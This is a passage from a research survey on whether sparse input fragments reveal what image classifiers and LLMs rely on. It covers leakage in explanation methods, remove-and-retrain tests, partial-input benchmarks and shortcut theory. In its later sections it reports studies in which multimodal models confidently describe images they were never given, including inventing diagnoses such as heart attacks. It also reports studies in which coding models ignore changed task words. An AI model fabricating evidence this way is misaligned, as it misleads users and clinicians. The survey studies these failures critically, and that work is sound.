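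In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report a more extreme case with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector network receives the whole image and selects a few pixels, and a predictor network predicts the class from those pixels. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the predictor reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The selector had in effect classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues also prove that the optimal solution for methods that penalise each selected feature is to select at most one, if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes.

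Their remedy, EVAL-X, scores the selected pixels with a separate network trained on randomly masked images. Random masks carry no information about the digit, so this network can't learn to infer the digit from which pixels were selected. Its accuracy on L2X's single pixels was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. That may be partly because it was trained on images that kept about half their pixels, so a single pixel was unfamiliar input. But one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the diagnosis is surely right.

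EVAL-X doesn't detect every leak. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an experiment that selected words from film reviews by how strongly they correlate with the label a model had predicted. The selection used nothing else from the model, yet the resulting explanations passed the test. This is the text equivalent of choosing bright pixels for A and dark ones for B. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition that covers known examples of such leaks. An explanation is "encoding" if it predicts the label better than the selected values alone seem to allow.

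### Leakage in the overinterpretation study

To avoid giving away the answer, Carter and colleagues searched for pixels that supported the label the network predicted, rather than the true label. But they did this for both training and test photographs, so every fragment could encode the network's prediction, which was correct more than 92% of the time. A new network that learned to recover that prediction would be almost as accurate as the old one, even if the pixels showed little of the object.

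If this happened, the accuracy of a new network should depend on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on the new network's own design. The CIFAR-10 results fit this prediction:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
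| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

The match also holds on the harder photographs in CIFAR-10.1, where the ResNet20 that chose the pixels scored 82.80% on its fragments and new ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 fragments scored 82.56%.

On ImageNet, new networks trained on selected pixels ranked the right label first more often than networks trained on random pixels, by 7 points for Inception v3 and 10 for ResNet50. When any of the top five answers counted, the lead shrank to about 1 point for ResNet50 and disappeared for Inception v3. This also hints that the selection mainly passes on the old network's first choice, which doesn't help when that choice is wrong.

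None of this proves a leak. The scores would also match if the fragments preserve real evidence from the photographs, which the old network used and the new ones learned to use in the same way. In a supplementary experiment, Carter and colleagues randomly shifted and mirrored the fragments during training, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. This counts against the simplest kind of code, the left–right code in the noise images, because mirroring would destroy it. The new networks don't need information about which side of the picture the pixels came from, but they could still use the pixels' arrangement relative to one another, or the choice of values.

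The much lower accuracy of networks trained on random pixels doesn't answer the question either, because the gap in accuracy combines two effects. The selected pixels may show more of the object than random ones do, and the choice of pixels may reveal the old network's answer.

Four further controls could separate them:

- *Masks alone.* Train a network on black-and-white masks. High accuracy would show that the positions are enough.
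- *Shuffled values.* Keep each mask but fill its positions with pixel values from other photographs. If accuracy stays high, the new networks don't need the original values.
- *Hidden masks.* Fill the gaps so that a network can't tell kept pixels from filler, and see whether accuracy survives. This would be difficult with 95% of the image missing.
- *Random labels.* Give each photograph an arbitrary label, search for pixels that make the old network output it, and train a new network to predict it. Success on new photographs would show that the search can write a label into a fragment through either positions or values.

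Carter and colleagues report none of these controls, so the case for leakage in their study is an inference from its design and from results with other masks, not an experimental finding. The random-label control seems especially worth running, because a similar search has already made a vision transformer more than 90% confident in arbitrary labels.

### Remove-and-retrain tests

Researchers also use retraining to judge attribution methods, and the flaws they have found there apply to fragments too. Hooker and colleagues introduced the standard test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains new networks on the result. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. Carter's group did nearly the reverse by keeping the pixels that mattered most.

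An artificial example shows why Hooker and colleagues wanted retraining. They created data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and removed the uninformative ones first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made this bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. When they ran the test on photographs, several popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings, and only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly did better.

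Hooker and colleagues point out two limits of their method. First, the ranking describes the decisions of the original network, not the retrained one. Second, if several features contain the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed, so a feature the original network relied on can appear unimportant.

The mask can also reveal the class, which keeps accuracy high after the important pixels are gone. To study this mask leakage, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed filler colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. It rose to 0.61 when they filled each gap with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which made the mask harder to detect. With this filler, the rankings were also much the same with and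 without retraining, so their version of the test, ROAD, skips retraining and takes about 1% as long.

Both tests also favour blurry importance maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar benefit from smoothing one method's maps on CIFAR-10.

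This is probably because a blurry map removes whole regions, while a sharp one removes scattered pixels whose neighbours contain much the same information. Song and colleagues show how large this effect is by randomly removing parts of bird photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered at random | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
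| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Carter's fragments also consist of scattered pixels. People can't recognise much in them, but the pixels may capture colours and brightness from many parts of a photograph, so high accuracy after retraining is less surprising than it would be for a single small patch of the same size.

### What survives the objections

The original networks do give confident answers to the fragments. Hase and colleagues accept this kind of finding, though they object to how people interpret it. If someone replaces features in a trained model's input and its answer changes, the replacement certainly caused the change. The result is equally certain when the answer stays the same. A confident "ship" from 25 pixels on grey is real behavior of the network, and it matters to anyone whose system may receive damaged or unusual images.

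The method also does not explain the results for random pixels, because a random choice reveals nothing about the label and the new networks were trained on the same kind of image they were tested on. About 50 random pixels of a small photograph were enough for five times the accuracy of guessing, and with a random tenth of the pixels, networks still labelled most ImageNet photographs correctly. Sparse sets of pixels in these photographs therefore contain a great deal of information about the labels.

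Selected fragments must also contain some information besides a code learned during retraining. Networks trained only on whole photographs had no chance to learn such a code, yet they were more than twice as accurate on another network's fragments as on random pixels. The evidence is stronger for text, where a second SNLI model usually agreed with the first on shortened examples without any retraining. But a search can favour words generally associated with the predicted label, so agreement doesn't show that those words drove the original decision.

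The results don't support the strongest claim, that 5% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph contain nearly all the evidence a network needs and that this is a property of the dataset. The search for those pixels may have contributed an unknown amount to the 92% to 95% accuracy behind the claim. An experimenter can avoid this problem by removing the same part of every input, such as the whole question or the whole image, because the choice of what to remove then can't depend on the answer.

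## Large language models that answer from part of the question

A partial-input test removes the same part of every input and measures how often a model still answers correctly. It needs only the model's answers, not its scores or internals, so it works on large language models (LLMs) that companies offer only as online services.

Researchers used such tests early on for entailment, the task of judging a hypothesis against a premise. In 2018 they trained hypothesis-only models, which never saw the premise. These models should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, but they often did better because the hypotheses contained cues. For example, if the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to add "not" when they needed a contradiction, that word would predict the label without the premise. Such cues probably also helped the entailment model of Feng and colleagues keep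 its answers when only a word or two of the hypothesis remained.

Hypothesis-only models are trained on partial inputs, so their success shows that a dataset contains cues, but not that a model trained on both sentences relies on them. Tests on LLMs provide more direct evidence about whether a model relies on such cues, because they give the partial input to the same model that normally receives the whole input.

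### Multiple choice without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open LLMs the answer options but not the questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, including history and logic) and HellaSwag (common sense). Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the LLM did significantly better than a baseline of always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the correct answer.

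The researchers then tested three explanations. One was that the models had memorised the benchmarks. To check this, they supplied the question but left the options blank, omitted them or filled all four with the correct answer. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and the models rarely beat the baseline. This rules out only memorisation of the letters, since a model might have memorised the text of an answer without its letter.

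Another possibility was that single options contain cues, such as a word that often appears in wrong answers. The researchers showed the models each option alone and asked whether it was true or false. They converted the verdicts into a score comparable to ordinary accuracy. If a model calls *n* options true and the correct one is among them, it scores 1/*n*, the chance of picking the correct one from those options at random. It scores 0 if it calls only wrong options true, and 0.25 if it calls every option false. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have gained something by comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they judged the options one at a time, which fits the idea that the style of an option reveals whether it is correct.

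The third explanation was that a model can infer the missing question. When the researchers asked the LLMs to guess the question and then answer it, accuracy was about the same as with the options alone. They examined 43 ARC items for which LLaMA-2 had picked the correct answer after guessing a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original. Models therefore sometimes infer the question, but this explains only part of their success.

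### What the reasoning traces contain

Newer LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives some evidence of how they choose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 such models with and without the questions, and with and without reasoning. All the models scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models were given the question, but in only 15 when they were not. When GPT-5 Mini was given only the options, letting it reason for longer raised its accuracy only slightly.

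One of the researchers read 180 traces that three models had written for ARC items without questions, and sorted them by strategy.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | "Need energy to survive" stands out as universally true |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding what options have in common | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
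| Inferring the question | It must ask how to ensure reliable results |
| Picking on a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Only the last strategy requires none of the skills that the item should test. Shallow cues were also less common in the traces that led to correct answers. When a model inferred a question and then answered correctly, the inferred question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the answer was wrong, it matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Models that answer the question they infer would produce this pattern. Memorization could also produce it, although no inferred question repeated the original word for word.

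A trace may not describe what produced the answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks for this. In one, GPT-5 predicted a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time. In another, the researchers planted cues such as duplicate options, and these cues appeared in the traces. The checks make the traces useful evidence, but they can't show that a trace includes every cue the model used.

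One item shows how a shallow cue can lead a model to the correct answer without the question. The hidden question asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options, which were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which became the correct answer, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. Exam-writing guidelines already advise making all the options similar in kind, and doing so here removed the cue.

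### Why partial-input success is not always a fault

Students who partly know a subject also rule out options and guess what an exam question is meant to test. The prompts in the 2025 study told the models to use "any strategy necessary", so the researchers had asked for informed guesses. A correct guess without the question does not show that a model ignores the question when it has one, just as the one-word Tesla question did not show that DrQA ignores the other words.

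How much the question improves the score matters more. On ARC and MMLU it improved scores a great deal. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level items, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly the same with and without the question when they answered without reasoning. Their ordinary scores on that benchmark may therefore come largely from the options. Reasoning clearly widened the gap between scores with and without the question, which suggests that these models use the question when they reason.

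The kitchen item is a defect in a benchmark however a model responds to it, because a correct answer is no evidence that the model knows any chemistry. An item that a model answers by inferring the question is less of a problem, since the model still needs the relevant knowledge to answer the question it inferred.

### Medical exams and newer models

The benchmarks in these studies are public, so a model that seems to infer a question may have memorized it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) examined this using multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They gave each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question, and another LLM judged whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026, on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%.

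Some of these successes must come from memory and some from inference, because four related diagnoses can narrow down what a question is about. The test can't separate the two, but it gives an idea of how much memory could matter. Models were 7.4 points more accurate, on average, on the questions they could reconstruct. But for every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly and could not reconstruct, at between 55.9% and 71.0% of the total. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity doesn't account for most of the score. This is plausible, though familiarity might also help a model answer a question that it can't reconstruct from the options.

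They also ran the opposite test, showing the question but hiding the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop occurs because models can no longer guess from the options. A model that answered 50.9% of the questions correctly without options and picked at random from four options on the rest would score about 63%. The remaining 19 points suggest that the options also help models recall the answer or eliminate alternatives. Some questions may also have several acceptable answers when the options are hidden. The two models with specialised medical training had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

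### Coding problems with most of the description deleted

A model is much less likely to write a working program by luck than to pick the right answer from four choices. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and edited each description in up to ten cumulative steps. One series of edits deleted words, another replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, and a third changed the task by swapping words, such as "max" for "min". The researchers then ran each resulting program against the tests for the original problem. They did the whole experiment twice, once with the original function name in the code that the model had to complete and once with the name replaced by "solved".

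| Edit to the description | Programs passing the original tests, name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 85% | 65% |
| Substituting obscure terms | 56% | 46% |
| Swapping words to change the task | 46% | 34% |

Only three of the study's six models took part in the deletion test: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They solved about 85% to 92% of the unedited problems, and almost as many with up to 90% of the description deleted, as long as the function name was shown. The 90% figure is slightly uncertain because the paper in one place describes each step as deleting a tenth of the *remaining* words, and ten such steps would leave about 35% of the text.

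The fragments in this experiment still carry meaning. Any programmer can infer most of what to write from a function name such as "longestPalindrome", and the code also showed what kind of input the function takes. With the name hidden, the pass rate declined slowly and collapsed only after at least 80% of the words were removed.

Memory is a serious rival explanation. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, and a model that has seen a problem many times needs only enough text to identify it. The function name would then be enough to recall the solution. Ismailov and Asanova favour this explanation and describe the models as falling back on memorised templates. But their experiment can't confirm it, because a descriptive name both identifies a known problem and explains the task. Repeating the deletions on new, unpublished problems with equally descriptive names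 would help separate the two explanations. If models still solved the problems, the name would be enough as a description, whereas failure would make memory the better explanation for the LeetCode results.

Whether passing was wrong is also debatable. A person who received a garbled description might ask what it meant, but the models could not ask because the researchers required them to return code.

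The swapped words are better evidence that models ignore part of a prompt, because the decisive word is present and contradicts the familiar task. Ismailov and Asanova count a program as reacting to the change if it fails the original tests, and only 54% did. Some of those failures must be ordinary errors, since the models also failed on 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. Some swaps may also have left the old solution correct, so a program could pass without ignoring the change. The 54% is an average over prompts with up to ten accumulated swaps. Pass rates fell as swaps accumulated, so the share of programs that reacted to a single swap was presumably below 54%.

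The results for obscure terms are harder to interpret. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. After the edit replaced "characters" with "phonemes", all six models still wrote a program that splits the string at its spaces. Many programmers would probably do the same, because a string contains no phonemes and the old task is the most sensible reading. Versions of the models that reason before answering were no better at noticing changes. With obscure terms, their pass rate on the original tests was 4 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary versions.

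### Sentence patterns as a cue to the subject

The grammar of a prompt can also serve as a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about geography usually follow one template and questions about food another, a model might learn to infer the topic from the template. In the paper's example, a model answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning.

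To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers collected facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. They divided the facts into 17 kinds, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording deliberately bland, such as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so that only the grammar indicated the kind of fact. They trained OLMo-2, a family of open LLMs, on 21,606 of these sentences, then asked the models for the same facts in the original pattern and in a pattern from another subject area. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

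| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from the same area | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Moving a fact into another area's pattern cut accuracy by more than half, even though the meaning stayed much the same. Within the original pattern, replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference. The model with 7 billion parameters depended on the pattern about as much as the one with 1 billion.

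The row for random words limits what one can conclude from the Paris example. When the sentence kept its grammar but made no sense, accuracy fell to 0.13, so the pattern alone was rarely enough. The models seem to have needed a fluent sentence in the familiar pattern, but its meaning then had little effect on their answers. The experiment also used a perfect link between pattern and subject, which never occurs in real text. It therefore shows that LLMs can learn such a link but doesn't measure how often they learn it from ordinary data.

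To test existing models, Shaib and colleagues used prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions that was part of OLMo-2's training. One task was to judge the sentiment of short texts. They compared prompts from "in-domain" and "cross-domain" templates, replacing words with synonyms in both. OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 on the in-domain prompts and 0.48 on the cross-domain ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

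These drops are weaker evidence than they look. Shaib and colleagues didn't know which templates a model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly. A model that was only sensitive to rewording would also do better on near-copies of prompts it had answered correctly than on near-copies of prompts it had got wrong. OLMo-2's other results don't fit the theory well either. If grammar is the cue, accuracy within the domain should stay high with antonyms and random words, but it fell to 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. By the paper's own scheme, that looks more like reliance on particular words. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm what those models trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

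### Questions about images that nobody supplied

Many LLMs now accept images, and the obvious partial-input test for them is to leave the image out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached and no mention that it was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such a description a mirage. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. When asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

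This is closer to overinterpretation than the multiple-choice tests are, because nobody had asked the models to guess. A person who received the same message would say that the picture was missing.

The invented images often led to correct answers. Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The scores averaged 70% to 80% across four models and six benchmarks, and ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

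The ratio does not correct for guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67% without using any cue. The paper's numbers also vary between experiments. In a later part of the study, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) about microscope images without seeing them, less than half of its 69% with the images.

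When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. They infer that a model behaving as if it had an image uses cues that it doesn't use when it guesses openly. A simpler possibility is that an instruction to guess makes the model put less work into the answer. Either way, benchmark designers who look for questions that can be answered without the image by asking a model to guess will miss some.

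The researchers also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it outperformed the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions. But the researchers then trained it on hundreds of thousands of questions in the same style. The result shows that a model can do very well on ReXVQA without the X-rays, but it doesn't show that the large models answer without using them.

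### Text-only scores on other benchmarks

Other groups have found similar scores for video. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models the questions and options from three video benchmarks but not the videos. On MMVU, which tests college-level knowledge, GPT-5 answered 57.1% of the questions correctly.

| Accuracy without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
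|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

To score 57.1% on MMVU, GPT-5 would have to answer about 47% of the questions correctly without guessing, if it guessed the rest at random. Zhang and colleagues describe four ways a model can answer correctly from part of the question. The wording may reveal the answer, as when a question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it and one option is that it becomes more colourful. The model can use general knowledge, such as that a person climbing down a cliff relies on a rope. It can eliminate unlikely options, as when the choices for where someone pours cooking oil are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. It may also assume a typical scene, such as a cat grooming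 itself, and be right.

Newer models in the table score higher than older ones when the video is withheld. To prevent this, VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer from text, but such a filter goes out of date as models learn more. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra accuracy models gain from the video has often stayed flat or shrunk. This could happen even if newer models process video just as well, because once a model can answer a question from the text, the video can no longer improve its score on that question.

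For still images, *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks by giving five models only the text of each question eight times and averaging the results. Accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, whose questions are about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. *MMGist* then discarded the 40.7% of questions that the models answered correctly from the text more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. Most of the five models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models might have answered more of the questions correctly.

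### Blaming the model or the benchmark

High scores without the image could mean that models make little use of images or that the questions don't require them. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) chose 540 images with questions from 21 existing sources and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. Some were harder versions of the original question, and one was based on the image alone. Because the image stays the same, differences in scores between the versions must come from the questions. The team tested six small open models with and without the images.

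On the original questions, these models scored between 40% and 69% with the image and between 5% and 9% without it. On the new questions, they scored between 1.5% and 9.4% without it. The gap on the original questions shows that the models use the images, so the high text-only scores on AI2D and MMMU are mainly a problem with those benchmarks. A model can answer such questions from the text, so its score is poor evidence that it can read a diagram.

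The contrast has limits. Singla and colleagues did not test any proprietary models without images because of the cost, and a larger model might infer more from the same questions. AI2D is one of their sources, so the original questions can't fully explain the difference in scores. The form of the answers may matter more, because the new questions require a free-form answer, which another LLM compares with the correct one. A model therefore can't succeed by eliminating options or picking one at random.

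The results also don't rule out a separate fault in the models. An accuracy score counts both a wrong answer and an admission that there is no image as failures, so a model that confidently describes an image it was never given could score 5%. The mirage experiments are more informative about whether a model notices that its evidence is missing.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this fault to the way models train. Write *Q* for the question, *V* for the image and *A* for the answer. Standard training lowers a model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to correct answers. Compare the best possible model with the best one that never looks at the image:

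loss without looking − loss with looking = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose a set of X-ray questions always asks whether there is a fracture, and the image always settles the answer. A model that ignores the images misses 1 bit of information per question if the answer is "yes" for half of them, but only 0.29 bits if it is "yes" for 95%. Training data full of predictable answers therefore do little to teach a model to use the image, so some developers now train on questions that require it.

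The second part of their explanation is that ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or wrong image. Training therefore doesn't determine how a model responds to one, just as it doesn't for pixel fragments on grey. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills in the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the invented images are biased towards disease.

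One study tested ten open models on questions paired with a blank image, a wrong image of the right kind, or an unrelated image. Before any special training, the models answered as if they had the right evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. In a separate check with no image, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly on 46.1% of the questions. That figure includes lucky guesses, and on a four-option question five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. The differences between subjects are more informative, because the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten subject areas, which included chest X-rays and scanned documents.

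## Whether reliance on few cues predicts failure on new data

Reliance on a cue leads to failure only if the cue predicts the label in the training data, the model uses the cue, and the cue predicts the label less well in the new data. Nauta and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on coloured patches. These would still help it at a clinic that placed them only beside benign lesions, but it might miss cancers at a clinic that also placed them beside malignant ones.

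A sufficient subset is evidence about the model's use of a cue. It contains no information about new data, so it can predict failure there only if there is some regularity in how cues behave.

### One true feature and one shortcut

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) separates the three conditions in a very simple setting. The label *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives two features that take the same two values. The true feature *Z* is related to the label in the same way in every data source, while the shortcut *S*'s relation to the label varies between sources. For example, *Z* could be the shape of a lesion, *S* the presence of a patch, and each source a clinic.

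A feature with correlation ρ agrees with the label in (1 + ρ)/2 of cases: always if ρ is 1, half the time if it is 0, never if it is −1. Li writes γ for the correlation of the true feature, ρ<sub>train</sub> for the shortcut's average correlation in the training data, and ρ<sub>test</sub> for its correlation in the new data. The classifier computes

score = *w*<sub>*Z*</sub>*Z* + *w*<sub>*S*</sub>*S*

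and answers with the sign of the score. Training chooses the two weights by minimising a standard loss plus a penalty on large weights.

Suppose the true feature is perfect (γ = 1) and the shortcut is positively but imperfectly correlated with the label in training. Giving the shortcut some weight lowers the training loss because it makes the classifier more confident in most of its correct answers. Li proves that *w*<sub>*S*</sub> ends up positive but smaller than *w*<sub>*Z*</sub>, so the true feature determines the prediction when the two disagree. The classifier therefore makes no errors on any source, even one where the shortcut always points to the wrong label, although it is less confident there.

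A masking test of this classifier would look alarming, even though the shortcut never causes an error. Masking *Z* replaces it with its average value, 0, which leaves the score *w*<sub>*S*</sub>*S*. So whenever the shortcut agrees with the label, it is enough by itself to preserve the decision against this fixed baseline.

The outcome changes if the true feature is noisy. When ρ<sub>train</sub> > γ, the shortcut gets the larger weight and the classifier always answers with the shortcut. Its error rate on new data is (1 − ρ<sub>test</sub>)/2, whereas a classifier that followed the true feature would have an error rate of (1 − γ)/2. The difference is

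excess error = (γ − ρ<sub>test</sub>)/2

The shortcut therefore does harm only if ρ<sub>test</sub> < γ, that is, if it has become less reliable than the true feature. The classifier does worse than a coin toss only if ρ<sub>test</sub> < 0.

In a numerical example, Li sets γ to 0.55 and ρ<sub>train</sub> to 0.80. The true feature is then right in 77.5% of training cases and the shortcut in 90%, so the classifier learns the shortcut. Li tests it on sources with ρ<sub>test</sub> = 0.70 and −0.30, and the table adds a source with a value between these two.

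| Source of data | Shortcut's correlation | Error of the trained classifier | Error if it followed the true feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| Shortcut slightly weaker | 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |
| Shortcut much weaker | 0.20 | 40% | 22.5% |
| Shortcut reversed | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so no measurement of it and its training data could distinguish the source with 15% errors from the one with 65%. Subset size also cannot show whether the classifier follows the true feature or the shortcut, because a single feature fixes the decision in both cases. We would need to know which feature it is to tell the two cases apart.

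Real networks combine thousands of cues, and Li doesn't claim that the model describes them. Subset size could still predict failure in practice if decisions that need few pixels or words tended to depend on cues that are unreliable in new data.

### Subset size, view count and errors

There is some evidence that a single network tends to rely on fewer pixels when it is wrong than when it is right. Carter and colleagues found that, for all three of their networks and at every confidence threshold, the CIFAR-10 images a network misclassified had smaller sufficient pixel subsets on average than those it classified correctly. The same was true for a sample of 2,000 images altered by noise, blur and other corruptions.

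They argue that confidence can't explain why misclassified images had smaller subsets. The networks were less confident about these images, and an image that starts just above the confidence threshold should lose few pixels before it falls below, which would leave a larger subset. This argument is good but not conclusive, because the networks were often more confident about a fragment than about the whole photograph, so confidence in the full image is a poor guide to how many pixels the search can remove. The predicted class could also explain the difference. Subset size varies a lot between classes, and a network that tends to misclassify images into classes that need few pixels would show the same pattern.

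Kawano and colleagues ran a ResNet-101 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted each image's views, the non-overlapping parts that each preserve the predicted class. The network correctly classified 53.8% of the images with one view, 80.8% of those with two, 86.5% of those with three and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Two-thirds of the rise comes between one view and two. Having only one view is therefore a useful warning of error, but accuracy differs by only about 2 percentage points between images with five views and those with nine.

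These two findings seem to conflict, since an image can contain many views only if each is fairly small. Perhaps wrong decisions tend to rest on a single small subset, while correct decisions have several small subsets, any one of which would be enough. The existing data can't confirm this because Carter and colleagues searched for only one subset per CIFAR-10 image. Across networks, the relation between subset size and accuracy even seems to reverse, since the newest and most accurate image classifiers in Kelly and colleagues' comparison needed the smallest part of the image.

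Differences in how hard images are to classify may explain much of the link between views and accuracy. Among photographs that the ResNet-101 labelled "pizza", those with more than five views showed typical pizzas with tomato sauce, cheese and toppings. Those with one view showed pizzas without sauce or toppings, or no pizza at all. An unusual image offers less evidence for its label and is easier to misclassify, whatever the network relies on. A low view count is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show that reliance on few cues caused the error.

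One could separate these explanations by comparing images with the same predicted class and confidence, and checking whether subset size or view count still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Neither group reports such a test. Kawano and colleagues compare view count with confidence, but only for ranking whole models. Across a range of ImageNet classifiers, the average view count on 1,000 images had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings. Average confidence did worse, mainly because it ranked the transformers incorrectly. View counts need no labels and were similar on training and new images, whereas confidence is inflated on images the network has trained on.

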